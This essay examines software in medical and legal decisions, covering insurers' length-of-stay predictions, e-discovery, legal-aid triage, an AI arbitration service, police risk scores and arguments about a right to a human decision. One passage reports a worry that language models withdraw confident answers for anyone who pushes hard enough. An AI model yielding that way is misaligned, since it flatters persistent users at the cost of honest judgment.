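The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell a reporter whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The maker of the eye test had to meet accuracy targets before selling it, whereas the Utah pilot is testing Doctronic's software on paying patients.

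A patient harmed by a bad renewal may struggle to get redress. The contract preserves her legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But the company's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. The state also waived the usual duty to keep a medical record and give her access to it, which could make a mistake harder to prove.

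### Insurers' predictions of how long care should last

Doctronic charges $4 a renewal and gains little from refusing one. By contrast, an insurer that predicts how long a patient will need care saves money when the stay is shorter. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients who leave hospital for a nursing facility will stay there, based on comparisons with past patients. Many of these patients belong to Medicare Advantage, a scheme in which the government pays private insurers a set amount for each member, so the insurer pays for a longer stay.

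Even an accurate forecast would be a bad rule for stopping payment, because an average for a group doesn't show whether a particular patient is ready to go home. Suppose patients with similar records stay 17 days on average, with stays ranging from 8 to 35 days. An insurer that stops paying on day 17 cuts off everyone who recovers more slowly than average.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of nH Predict's projections. If so, staff had little freedom to depart from the forecast, even though they formally made the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage. It describes the tool as a guide to help staff and families plan care, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

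Patients' families sued a health insurer in Minnesota in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family paid for his care until he died the following year. The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appeal win about 90% of the time, and they infer an error rate of 90%. That inference is too strong, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 1,000 patients are denied and two appeal, the insurer saves money on the other 998 whether or not the denials were right, and nobody learns how many were wrong.

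Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. This fits the families' account but doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the rise, since the company also changed other parts of the process.

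In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. He didn't rule on whether the software had made those decisions, leaving that question for the evidence, including the company's internal documents.

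California's legislature addressed the same problem with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. A health insurer may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers must also let state regulators inspect their tools. They may still automate approvals, which makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money rather than leaving a patient without care, as a wrong denial can.

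SB 1120 has two weaknesses. First, federal rules override most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so the law probably doesn't protect patients like Lokken. They depend instead on a federal rule, in force since 2024, that requires insurers to look at the individual patient and bars them from ending payment based only on a predicted length of stay. Second, a doctor can sign a denial without really making the decision. Reporters at ProPublica (2023) found that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the 300,000 denials they signed over two months with the help of a program that matched diagnoses to approved tests.

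## Which legal decisions have been handed to software?

In law, as in medicine, a person's signature on a decision doesn't show how much of it the person made. In a large lawsuit, software may exclude an email without any lawyer reading it. At a bail hearing, it usually only gives a score to the judge, who makes the decision. Between these extremes, legal-aid offices, a debt-recovery firm and an arbitration service use software with more or less human checking, and the people affected have not always agreed to it.

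### Finding documents for a lawsuit

In American and English lawsuits, each side may have to search its own files and hand over documents relevant to the dispute. A company may hold millions of emails, and paying lawyers to read them all can cost more than the claim is worth. In technology-assisted review, a lawyer labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns which words and other features go with each label. It then ranks the remaining documents by how likely the lawyer would be to label them relevant. Lawyers read from the top of the ranking, adding labels that are used to retrain the classifier, and stop when relevant documents become rare.

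Nobody reads the documents below the stopping point, so the software has in effect excluded them from the case. Lawyers still define relevance, choose where to stop, and check the documents they hand over for confidential legal advice. The classifier copies a human judgment without forecasting anything.

The usual measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. Its lawyers read the top 100,000 and find 60,000 relevant ones. They then read a random sample of 2,000 from the 900,000 they had left unread, and 20 of those, or 1%, turn out to be relevant. This suggests that the review missed about 9,000 documents, so

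recall = 60,000 / (60,000 + 9,000) ≈ 87%.

With a sample of this size, the true rate in the unread pile could reasonably be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%, which puts recall between about 81% and 92%. Recall also counts every document equally, so it would be the same whether the missing 9,000 were near-copies of a meeting invitation or included the email that proves the fraud.

Courts accepted this partly because the older methods were worse than lawyers had believed. Blair and Maron (1985) studied lawyers who used keywords to search about 40,000 documents from a case about a train accident. The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared software-assisted reviews with reviews in which people read everything. The software-assisted reviews found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, against 59% for the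 human readers, and selected far fewer irrelevant ones. Cormack had worked on some of the software-assisted reviews, so the comparison was not fully independent.

In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination suit that involved about three million emails. He compared the method with the available alternatives and the cost of reading everything rather than requiring perfection, and he noted that the employer had offered to show the other side the documents it used for training. By 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he considered it settled law that a party could search its own files this way if it wanted to. The English High Court approved the method in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*.

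These judges could rely on an opposing party with its own lawyers and a reason to look for mistakes. That party can question the sample, and the judge can order another search.

### Deciding who gets a legal-aid lawyer

The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for civil legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The offices it funds turned away about half of the requests they received because they lacked resources.

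Before a legal aid office can help, someone has to find out whether the applicant qualifies. Some criteria are simple, such as an income limit. Others depend on how the office interprets the applicant's description of the problem. For example, an office that takes eviction cases may exclude disputes between relatives. Criteria may also change when a grant ends. Software can apply an income limit as a fixed rule, but it needs a language model to read the applicant's description.

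Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, tested a system that combines the two. They ran eight language models, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.82 while keeping false negatives low. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Systems with the same F1 score can treat applicants very differently. If 100 eligible people apply, software with 82% precision and 82% recall turns away 18 of them and wrongly accepts 18 others. Software with 71% precision and 97% recall turns away only three but wrongly accepts about 40. Both systems score 0.82, but the second is much safer for applicants, provided that a staff member interviews everyone the software accepts. The interviewer can discover a wrong acceptance in a few minutes, though this leaves less time for other people's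 appointments.

A wrong refusal may go unnoticed. If the software tells a tenant with an eviction hearing in ten days that she doesn't qualify, she may conclude that she has no defence, when the office has only applied its rules about whom it serves. If she then skips the hearing, the landlord will probably win by default. The office's records will show only that she was ineligible, so the problem of selective labels arises here too.

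Misjudging urgency can do the same harm. If the software misses a court date in the tenant's message and puts her in the ordinary queue, her case may be accepted too late.

A legal-aid office can therefore let software accept people for interview or move them up the queue, but leave refusals to staff. If it can't afford to have staff decide every refusal, it could borrow the sampling test from document review. Staff could phone 200 randomly chosen people whom the software refused and count how many were eligible. If six were, the office would know that about 3% of the software's refusals were wrong, though it would still have to reach the people wrongly refused before their deadlines.

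### Small debts in England

Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, doing some of the work that a small business might otherwise pay a solicitor to do. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised the company as the first firm to provide legal services through AI. The company's software can write a reminder for £2, prepare a claim form for £50, and continue with the paperwork up to trial. It doesn't speak in court, where a judge decides the case.

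The regulator examined how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. It also needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces, but the regulator did not announce a rule requiring one of them to read every document first. Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, said at the launch that he would check every output at first and later check only samples. The Utah prescription contract loosens oversight in a similar way.

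Once the firm checks only samples, the client may be the only person who reads a letter before it goes out. The client can correct an invoice number, but has little reason to look for arguments in the debtor's favour. Suppose a customer withheld £900 because the goods arrived broken, and the software leaves this out of the claim. The customer can tell the judge about the damage if he replies, but if he ignores the claim, the court can enter a default judgment against him without a hearing. Unless he pays within a month, the judgment can damage his credit record for six years. He can ask the court to set it aside, but he has to act promptly and give a good reason.

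This risk predates the software, since creditors have long sent standard letters and bulk claims. Many small businesses give up on debts because a solicitor would cost more than they are owed. Cheap claims help those businesses, but probably also increase the number of people who have to answer a claim without a lawyer. The regulator described the firm's safeguards in its announcement but gave no error rate, so readers cannot tell from it how Garfield's claims compare with those that businesses write themselves.

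### A draft award for an arbitrator to sign

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit organisation, opened a service in which software drafts the decision (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The service takes two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone, without live witnesses. The limit was $25,000 per claim in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). Both parties have to opt in, and if either refuses, a human arbitrator hears the case in the ordinary way.

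The claimant uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the respondent answers. The software summarises what each side has filed, and the parties correct the summaries. The association assigns a human arbitrator, and either party can object to the choice. The software then produces an account of the whole case for the parties to comment on. After the arbitrator has reviewed the comments and confirmed the list of issues, the software analyses each issue and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before issuing it.

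The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. It worked with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. If the arbitrators behind those awards tended to undervalue a certain kind of claim, the system's drafts may undervalue it too. A lawyer writing on Mondaq also wonders how the association reconciles using these awards with the confidentiality of arbitration.

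The party review protects against factual mistakes. For example, a builder can point out that the software missed an invoice before anyone relies on the summary. But the parties never see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. They therefore can't correct the software's reasoning or tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

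The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" in the software's work. A lawyer writing on Mondaq complains that the association has given no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the file, and asks what will happen once high volumes make the work routine. An arbitrator who confirms the issues before seeing an analysis does some independent thinking, but she doesn't have to reach her own conclusion before reading the draft, so automation bias could still affect the result. Counting how often arbitrators change the outcome, and doing a blind review of some of the same files, would help show whether the arbitrator's review works.

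The association claims that the service cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%. These figures seem to come more from testing than from use, because the association had already published the 20–25% figure, and savings of "35% or greater", in October 2025, before the service opened. In February 2026 the service had one case on its docket, according to The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. The association handles more than half a million cases a year, so hardly anyone had chosen the software by then.

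Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a different estimate from the association, that case times could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45. This is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the association's other figure. Mondaq describes a timetable in which the respondent has ten business days to answer and the parties then file three submissions at ten-day intervals. These steps take about six weeks before an award, so the shorter estimate is possible only if parties file early or the clock starts later.

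The claimant pays $2,500 for the administration and the human arbitrator, which is 10% of the largest claim allowed but half of a $5,000 claim. Bridget McCormack, the association's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, defends the project partly by saying that "92 percent of Americans" can't afford help with legal problems. She seems to be applying to all Americans a Legal Services Corporation figure that covers only the problems of people on low incomes. A cheaper procedure could still help small builders who now write off bad debts, if the other side agrees to use it.

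The parties may choose an advisory decision, but an ordinary award is binding and very hard to overturn. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, but they generally can't review her reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

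Judges have said little about how far an arbitrator may rely on software. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which predates the AI Arbitrator, a consumer accused one of the association's arbitrators of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether such use was allowed. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on an award from an AI-assisted process, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* has since reported a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. In January 2026, California's Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the Assembly.

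In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a related product, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator but involves no human arbitrator and produces no award. One party uploads material for both sides and receives a simulated decision to help it decide whether to settle. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* gave August as the launch date, and by then the association had extended the plan from construction to other commercial disputes.

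A simulated decision binds nobody, but it can affect how a dispute ends. A subcontractor may accept $8,000 instead of pursuing $20,000 because the simulated decision went against her, and that decision depends partly on how fairly she presented her opponent's case. Because the two products share their reasoning, a party could also test several versions of its argument on the simulator before filing the best one with the AI Arbitrator. Its opponent could do the same, but a large contractor with many disputes would have more practice and more reason to pay for the simulator.

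According to *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act classifies generative AI as high-risk if it settles a legal conflict in place of a judge, but not if it is a chatbot that answers legal questions or drafts a complaint. Developers must assess the risks of high-risk systems before putting them on the market. The company that supplies the chatbot has fewer legal obligations, although a legal-aid applicant or a small creditor may depend just as heavily on its advice, even when that advice is bad.

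### Risk scores in police custody and at bail hearings

Suspects under arrest have no chance to opt in to being assessed by software. In May 2017 police in Durham, in the north-east of England, launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Cambridge University. It helped custody officers decide what happens to a person after an arrest. The police also used it in a programme called Checkpoint, which offered people at moderate risk of reoffending an alternative to prosecution.

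HART predicted whether a person would commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none over the next two years. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, its developers built 509 decision trees from records of 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. Each tree predicted one of the three outcomes using some of 34 facts, most of them about the person's criminal history. HART's forecast was the outcome predicted by the most trees.

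Senior officers had decided beforehand that rating a future serious offender too low was worse than rating a harmless person too high, and the developers weighted the training accordingly. The resulting model overestimated risk about twice as often as it underestimated it.

A test on 14,882 custody events from 2013 gave the results below, scaled here to 1,000 events.

| Forecast | Serious offence | Less serious offence | No offence | Total |
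|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate risk | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low risk | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |

HART put 628 of the 1,000 in the right group. Scantamburlo and colleagues compare this with random guessing in proportion to the size of each group, which would get about 41% right. Classifying everybody as moderate risk, a tougher comparison, would get 48% right. HART did better than either, but only about a third of the people it classified as high risk went on to commit a serious offence. More than half committed a less serious one, so they belonged to the moderate group for which Durham had designed Checkpoint. If officers followed the forecast, those people could lose their chance to avoid prosecution.

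HART's low-risk forecast meant that a person would commit no offence, and it was right 79% of the time. News reports gave the figure as 98%, but that is roughly the share of people classified as low risk who did not commit a serious offence. The training data came from Durham's own computer system, so even the 79% may include people who offended elsewhere.

The developers also used two measures based on postcodes, one of them a commercial classification of neighbourhoods. If police watch poorer areas more closely, they will record more offences there, and the model will rate the residents as riskier. The developers argued that no single measure could determine a forecast made by hundreds of decision trees, though they said they might remove one of the postcode measures. These measures could still have a smaller effect on many people's scores.

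Officers kept the final decision and seem to have often disagreed with the model. In a comparison of 888 custody events from late 2016, agreement was highest for moderate risk, at about 40%, and was only 1.6% for high risk. Officers were therefore not simply copying the forecasts, but the comparison does not show whether they or the model were right.

Durham stopped using HART in the early 2020s, but other British forces have continued similar work. Amnesty International UK (2025) reported that 32 forces had used software to predict where crimes would happen and 11 had used it to predict the behaviour of individuals. Prisons and probation services in England and Wales have used statistical risk scores since the 1990s.

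Many jurisdictions in the United States still use risk scores in pretrial decisions, mostly to help judges decide. New Jersey has given its judges Public Safety Assessment scores since 2017, when it largely stopped using cash bail. California's legislature passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment statewide, but voters rejected it in 2020. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, with warnings about its limits.

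Kentucky went further towards automation. From 2017 its courts let pretrial staff release certain people charged with nonviolent misdemeanours without waiting for a judge, if their risk scores were low enough. Everyone else still went before a judge. This is a form of deferral in which a score alone can lead to release but not to detention. A mistaken release can still harm a victim.

### Consent, stakes and the chance to undo a mistake

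| Use | Who agreed to the software | What a mistake can cost | How someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | The party searching its files; the other side can object | A claim or defence, for lack of evidence | A further search, if anyone suspects a gap |
| Legal-aid intake | Applicants, who may have no alternative | A home or income, for lack of a lawyer | A new application, if time remains |
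| Small claims | The creditor but not the debtor | Up to £10,000 and a good credit record | A defence, or a request to set the judgment aside |
| AI Arbitrator | Both parties | Up to $25,000 | A court challenge on narrow grounds |
| Custody and bail scores | The police or the court, but not the suspect | Jail or prosecution; a new crime after release | A new hearing, which can't give back days in jail |

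Consent is strongest with the AI Arbitrator, whose decisions are also among the hardest to undo. That is reasonable for two construction firms that already know what they are disputing and can weigh a quick answer against the risk of a wrong one. It would be much less reasonable for a customer who accepted the procedure years earlier in the small print of a phone contract. The association expects the tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government. An existing contract that names the association's rules doesn't commit anyone to the AI Arbitrator, but the National Law Review already advises lawyers to consider whether new contracts should mention AI-assisted arbitration. If companies write it into their standard terms, customers could be treated as having agreed to it just because they clicked "accept".

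The amount at stake alone is an equally poor guide. A $25,000 award may be a minor expense for a builder, while £900 may be a month's rent for a debtor. Even two nights in jail can cause a defendant to lose a job that no later hearing will restore.

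## When is a person owed a human decision?

Some lawyers and philosophers look for reasons to require a human decision even if software made fewer mistakes than the person it replaced, since an argument based only on software's mistakes would weaken as models improved. They argue that an institution may owe people reasons they can respond to, attention to their own case, someone accountable for the result, or a judge who could have been in their position.

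Two cases help test these arguments. In one, software reads a chest scan and reports whether it shows a tumour. In the other, software sets the length of a burglar's prison sentence. Suppose in both cases the software does better than the doctor or judge on the measure its designers chose.

### Four arguments, a scan and a sentence

If a judge explains that she added a year to a burglar's sentence because he showed no remorse, he can respond by producing the letter he wrote to the victim, or by arguing that remorse should count for less in someone who pleaded guilty at once. A language model can also read the letter and may change its answer, but it may do the same for anyone who pushes hard enough. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, reports that this tendency to withdraw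 confident answers is among the worries about AI held by Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales. A right to reply helps little unless the decision-maker can tell a good reply from a bad one. Judges fail at this too, but an appeal court can read their reasons.

A patient can contribute little to the reading of a scan. She might mention an old rib injury that explains a shadow, but her arguments can't change whether she has a tumour. She mainly needs a way to get the reading checked, by a second scan or a biopsy. The choice of treatment, however, depends on how she weighs the risks of surgery, and is hers to make.

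The demand for individual attention is harder to define. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which Huq's laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, a friend walks past and sees that the screen is blue. Huq also believes it is blue, but only because it usually is. If the screen was not blue, Huq was merely unlucky, but his friend's eyesight may be faulty, because her evidence, unlike his, depended on the state of the screen at that moment.

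A scan is like the friend's glance, since the image would probably look different if the patient had no tumour. It therefore provides individual evidence about her, whether software or a radiologist reads it. A finding that the burglar committed the crime also needs individual evidence. But a forecast that he will reoffend rests on what similar people did, whether software or a judge makes it. Huq sees no general objection to using such evidence for predictions. A serious objection remains that it is wrong to keep a man in prison longer because of what other people did. This objection applies to any forecasting in sentencing, so it gives no reason to prefer a human forecaster.

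Accountability matters in both cases but takes different forms. If software misses the tumour, the patient needs compensation, and the hospital needs to find the fault before it harms anyone else. A hospital or manufacturer can provide both without naming an individual reader. The burglar wants someone to justify the claim that he deserves five years in prison. A software company can pay damages for a defect, but it has no authority to make that claim on the public's behalf. A judge has that authority and exercises it in open court under her own name. This argument supports a human judge only if she controls the result. If she signs whatever the software produces, she takes the blame for a decision she didn't make, which is Green's complaint about oversight rules.

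Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect arguments about human intuition to weaken as technology improves. They base their own argument on equality. In a democracy, they say, people who make decisions should themselves be exposed to the effects of such decisions. A juror who convicts a defendant could later be a defendant herself. She judges with that possibility in mind, and her verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves. Software can't be a defendant or go to prison, so in their view it can't judge on these terms.

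This argument barely applies to the scan. A radiologist may get cancer one day, but her reading reports a fact and doesn't exercise power over a fellow citizen. The argument applies much better to the criminal sentence, although a well-paid judge is unlikely to stand trial for burglary. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversal is valuable for the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the purpose is to keep sentences no harsher than citizens would accept for themselves, citizens could set limits in advance for the software to apply.

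In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that a judge who could have been the defendant finds it easier to show mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Huq replies to arguments of this kind that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. But a defendant could have a right to a judge capable of mercy without having a right to mercy itself, just as a job applicant can be entitled to have someone read her application without being entitled to the job. The claim that mercy can't be automated is more doubtful. A program could shorten some sentences for people in pitiable circumstances, and whether this would be mercy depends on whether mercy requires someone to feel compassion.

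A patient has little reason to insist that a human read her scan if software does it better and she can get the result checked. A burglar awaiting sentencing has a stronger claim to a human decision, because no test can confirm that a sentence is right. Knowing how often people like him reoffend doesn't establish how long he deserves to spend in prison.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

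Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all. His main objection is that such a right focuses on one person's case and neglects everyone else's. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. But if everyone could get that second look, people whom the software correctly refused would appeal too, and reviewers can't easily tell them apart from people in Taylor's position. Huq also suspects that wealth or education will be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of their cases.

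Suppose software refuses 1,000 people a home, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50, 40 appeal, along with 200 of the other 950. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the right ones, so they correct 32 errors and make 20 new ones, and the total number of errors falls from 50 to 38. If only 10 of the 50 appeal, the reviewers correct 8 errors and still make 20, and the total rises to 62. Even then, the appeals do more good than harm if wrongly refusing someone a home is more than two and a half times as bad as wrongly granting one.

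Huq cites evidence that people often make results worse. In one study, probation officers who overrode a risk score made its predictions less accurate. He also cites the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The probation study is direct evidence of error, but the sentencing figures show only that judges disagreed, and Huq accepts that disparity alone doesn't prove a system is flawed. He was also writing before the Dane County results, in which the tool alone would have done no better than the judges.

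He is equally sceptical that people are owed reasons. The state makes many decisions without giving any, from police stops to the Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. In his view, designers supply the reasons for a machine's decision in advance, when they choose its target and data. He also doesn't assume that a human decision shows more respect. A hurried official may rank a welfare applicant in public, dislike her and air her failings, so she might prefer an impersonal program.

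Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who apply it to a model whose estimates match how often events happen. He says that, at a minimum, the tool shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's common standards of performance. He leaves for later the standards it should meet on privacy, equality and fair procedure.

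For the patient with the scan, this right may be more useful than access to a tired radiologist, but it would be hard to enforce. She would need evidence about thousands of other scans to show that the software was faulty, and the hospital or manufacturer holds that evidence. If the software was well calibrated, she would have no complaint even if it had missed her tumour. Huq accepts this, noting that criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so society tolerates some wrongful convictions. But those courts still hear appeals from people who say they are innocent. Such appeals also reveal faults in the system, and Huq allows that individual reviews may help diagnose them.

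Although Huq disagrees with defenders of human judgment, he too would keep machines out of decisions where the data are too poor, where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. That last limit would leave a human judge to decide what a burglar deserves. But Huq describes it as a limit on what machines can do, not as anyone's right. Writing in 2020, before people could ask a chatbot for a moral argument, he thought machines would not overcome this limit in the foreseeable future. If they did, he would no longer have this objection to a machine judge, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still have theirs.

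### Comparing software with officials

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the failings of human officials. In a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, he includes among these implicit racial and gender bias, openness to overpersuasion and the problems of group decisions. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe legislatures, courts and the brain as also running algorithms, which can be harder to understand than software and easier to abuse. They ask governments to decide case by case, based on whether machine learning suits the task and would demonstrably improve on current practice.

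Software should be compared with the human decision-maker a person would actually get, but critics often compare it with an ideal official who reads every file. The actual alternative may be a doctor who spends about a second on a denial, as at Cigna, where a patient would have gained nothing by demanding a human decision.

The weakness of asking "what will work better" is that the answer depends on what the decision is for, as with the Virginia judges who spared young defendants despite their high scores. Comparing automation with current practice can also leave out a third option, a human process with more staff and time. Coglianese himself, as summarised in The Living Library's *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, acknowledges that an automated state might be less empathic even if it were smarter and more accountable, but warns against exaggerating how much empathy officials show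 now.

Many people would refuse the software whatever the comparison showed. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better, and gives a desire for agency as one cause. This preference doesn't create a right to a human decision, but it isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who wants agency wants a chance to affect the result, and a program that reads only fixed inputs doesn't give her one. Being heard may also increase legitimacy, meaning the reasons people have to accept a decision even when it goes against them. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links a fair hearing to greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this finding.

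### Vos on choosing and imposing machine decisions

Vos wants judges and lawyers to use AI widely, and he expects it to decide many routine cases as reliably as people do. But in three speeches in 2026 he argued that courts should not impose a machine's decision on anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) said that people must ultimately have a fundamental human right to have other people determine final outcomes, at least if they haven't accepted another method in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) explained why he treats courts differently from the rest of the state. A government may use AI to decide the amount of someone's pension, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the amount.

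He has few worries about people who choose to have a machine decide their dispute. He says eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. He sees no objection in principle to competent businesses agreeing to use the AI Arbitrator. He expects litigants to want software for tasks that resemble calculation, such as assessing damages for an injury or valuing a shareholder's stake.

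Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks a machine can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that others disagree. He said this in lectures, not in a ruling, so the question remains open. He is more certain that English courts could not replace human judges without legislation, even if both sides in an injury claim wanted software to assess the damages, because he considers the right to a human judge part of the constitutional settlement. Parliament would also have to decide whether to keep a final appeal to a person. Legislation might not be enough to impose a machine on an unwilling litigant, since the law would still have to satisfy Article 6.

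Vos finds it hardest to separate decisions that a machine makes from decisions that it helps a judge to make. He predicts that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them because of pressure on time and money. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and would use up much of the saving that justified the software. Judges in Dane County did go against the tool in about a quarter of cases, but they were holding hearings with the defendant present, not working through a pile of drafts.

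If Vos's prediction is right, a court could call machine decisions advice and impose them without any new law. He calls for an urgent debate about where to draw the line but doesn't say how to tell when advice has become a decision. Counting how often judges change the recommendations would help show this, as it would with the AI Arbitrator's drafts.

### Is consent free when the alternative is a long wait?

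Vos requires consent that is free and fully informed. He also expects people to choose machines because a machine can decide in minutes at little or no cost, while a human judge might take months or years. In his April speech he predicted that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic". A litigant can understand every detail of the software and still agree to it only because she can't wait months or years for a judge.

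A person can choose freely even when the choice is hard. Suppose a legal-aid charity has no money for more lawyers and offers an applicant a chatbot instead of turning her away. The offer leaves her no worse off, and the charity didn't cause the shortage. A court that offers software to people who have waited two years for a hearing is in a different position, because Article 6 guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time" and the court may already owe them a prompt human decision. If so, it is asking them to give up their right to a human decision in order to get a prompt one.

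The pressure to accept a machine's decision is greatest in criminal cases. Vos leaves open whether defendants should be able to agree to one. A man who has spent four months in jail awaiting trial on a charge that usually carries a three-month sentence would have a strong reason to accept any procedure that finished the case tomorrow, even one he thought unfair. His consent would mostly be a response to being in jail, so it would be poor evidence of the software's quality.

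Consent can fail even when nobody is in a hurry. Huq cites privacy research finding that people value their personal data differently depending on how the question is framed, and accept small rewards now in exchange for lasting losses. A litigant who chooses software to save £200 may give too little thought to the appeal she is signing away. One party also can't consent for the other. A landlord may want a decision today, while his tenant may need the weeks before a hearing to find a lawyer.

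A court could measure how much of the demand for software comes from the wait for a human hearing. It could offer a random tenth of eligible people a human hearing as soon as the software's decision and at the same price, then count how many still chose the software. If most did, the court could be fairly confident that they wanted it, but if hardly any did, they wanted a faster court instead. The court would have to pay for those hearings, but it owes them anyway if the wait is unreasonable.

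### What the law requires

Existing laws only partly follow these arguments. Some apply only when software decides alone, while others also cover decision support.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | No fully automated decision with serious effects unless an exception applies | Only if the decision-maker draws strongly on a score |
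| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Safeguards for automated decisions, with tighter limits on sensitive data | Only if the human involvement isn't meaningful |
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | A risk score may not determine a sentence | Yes |
| AI Act (EU) | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

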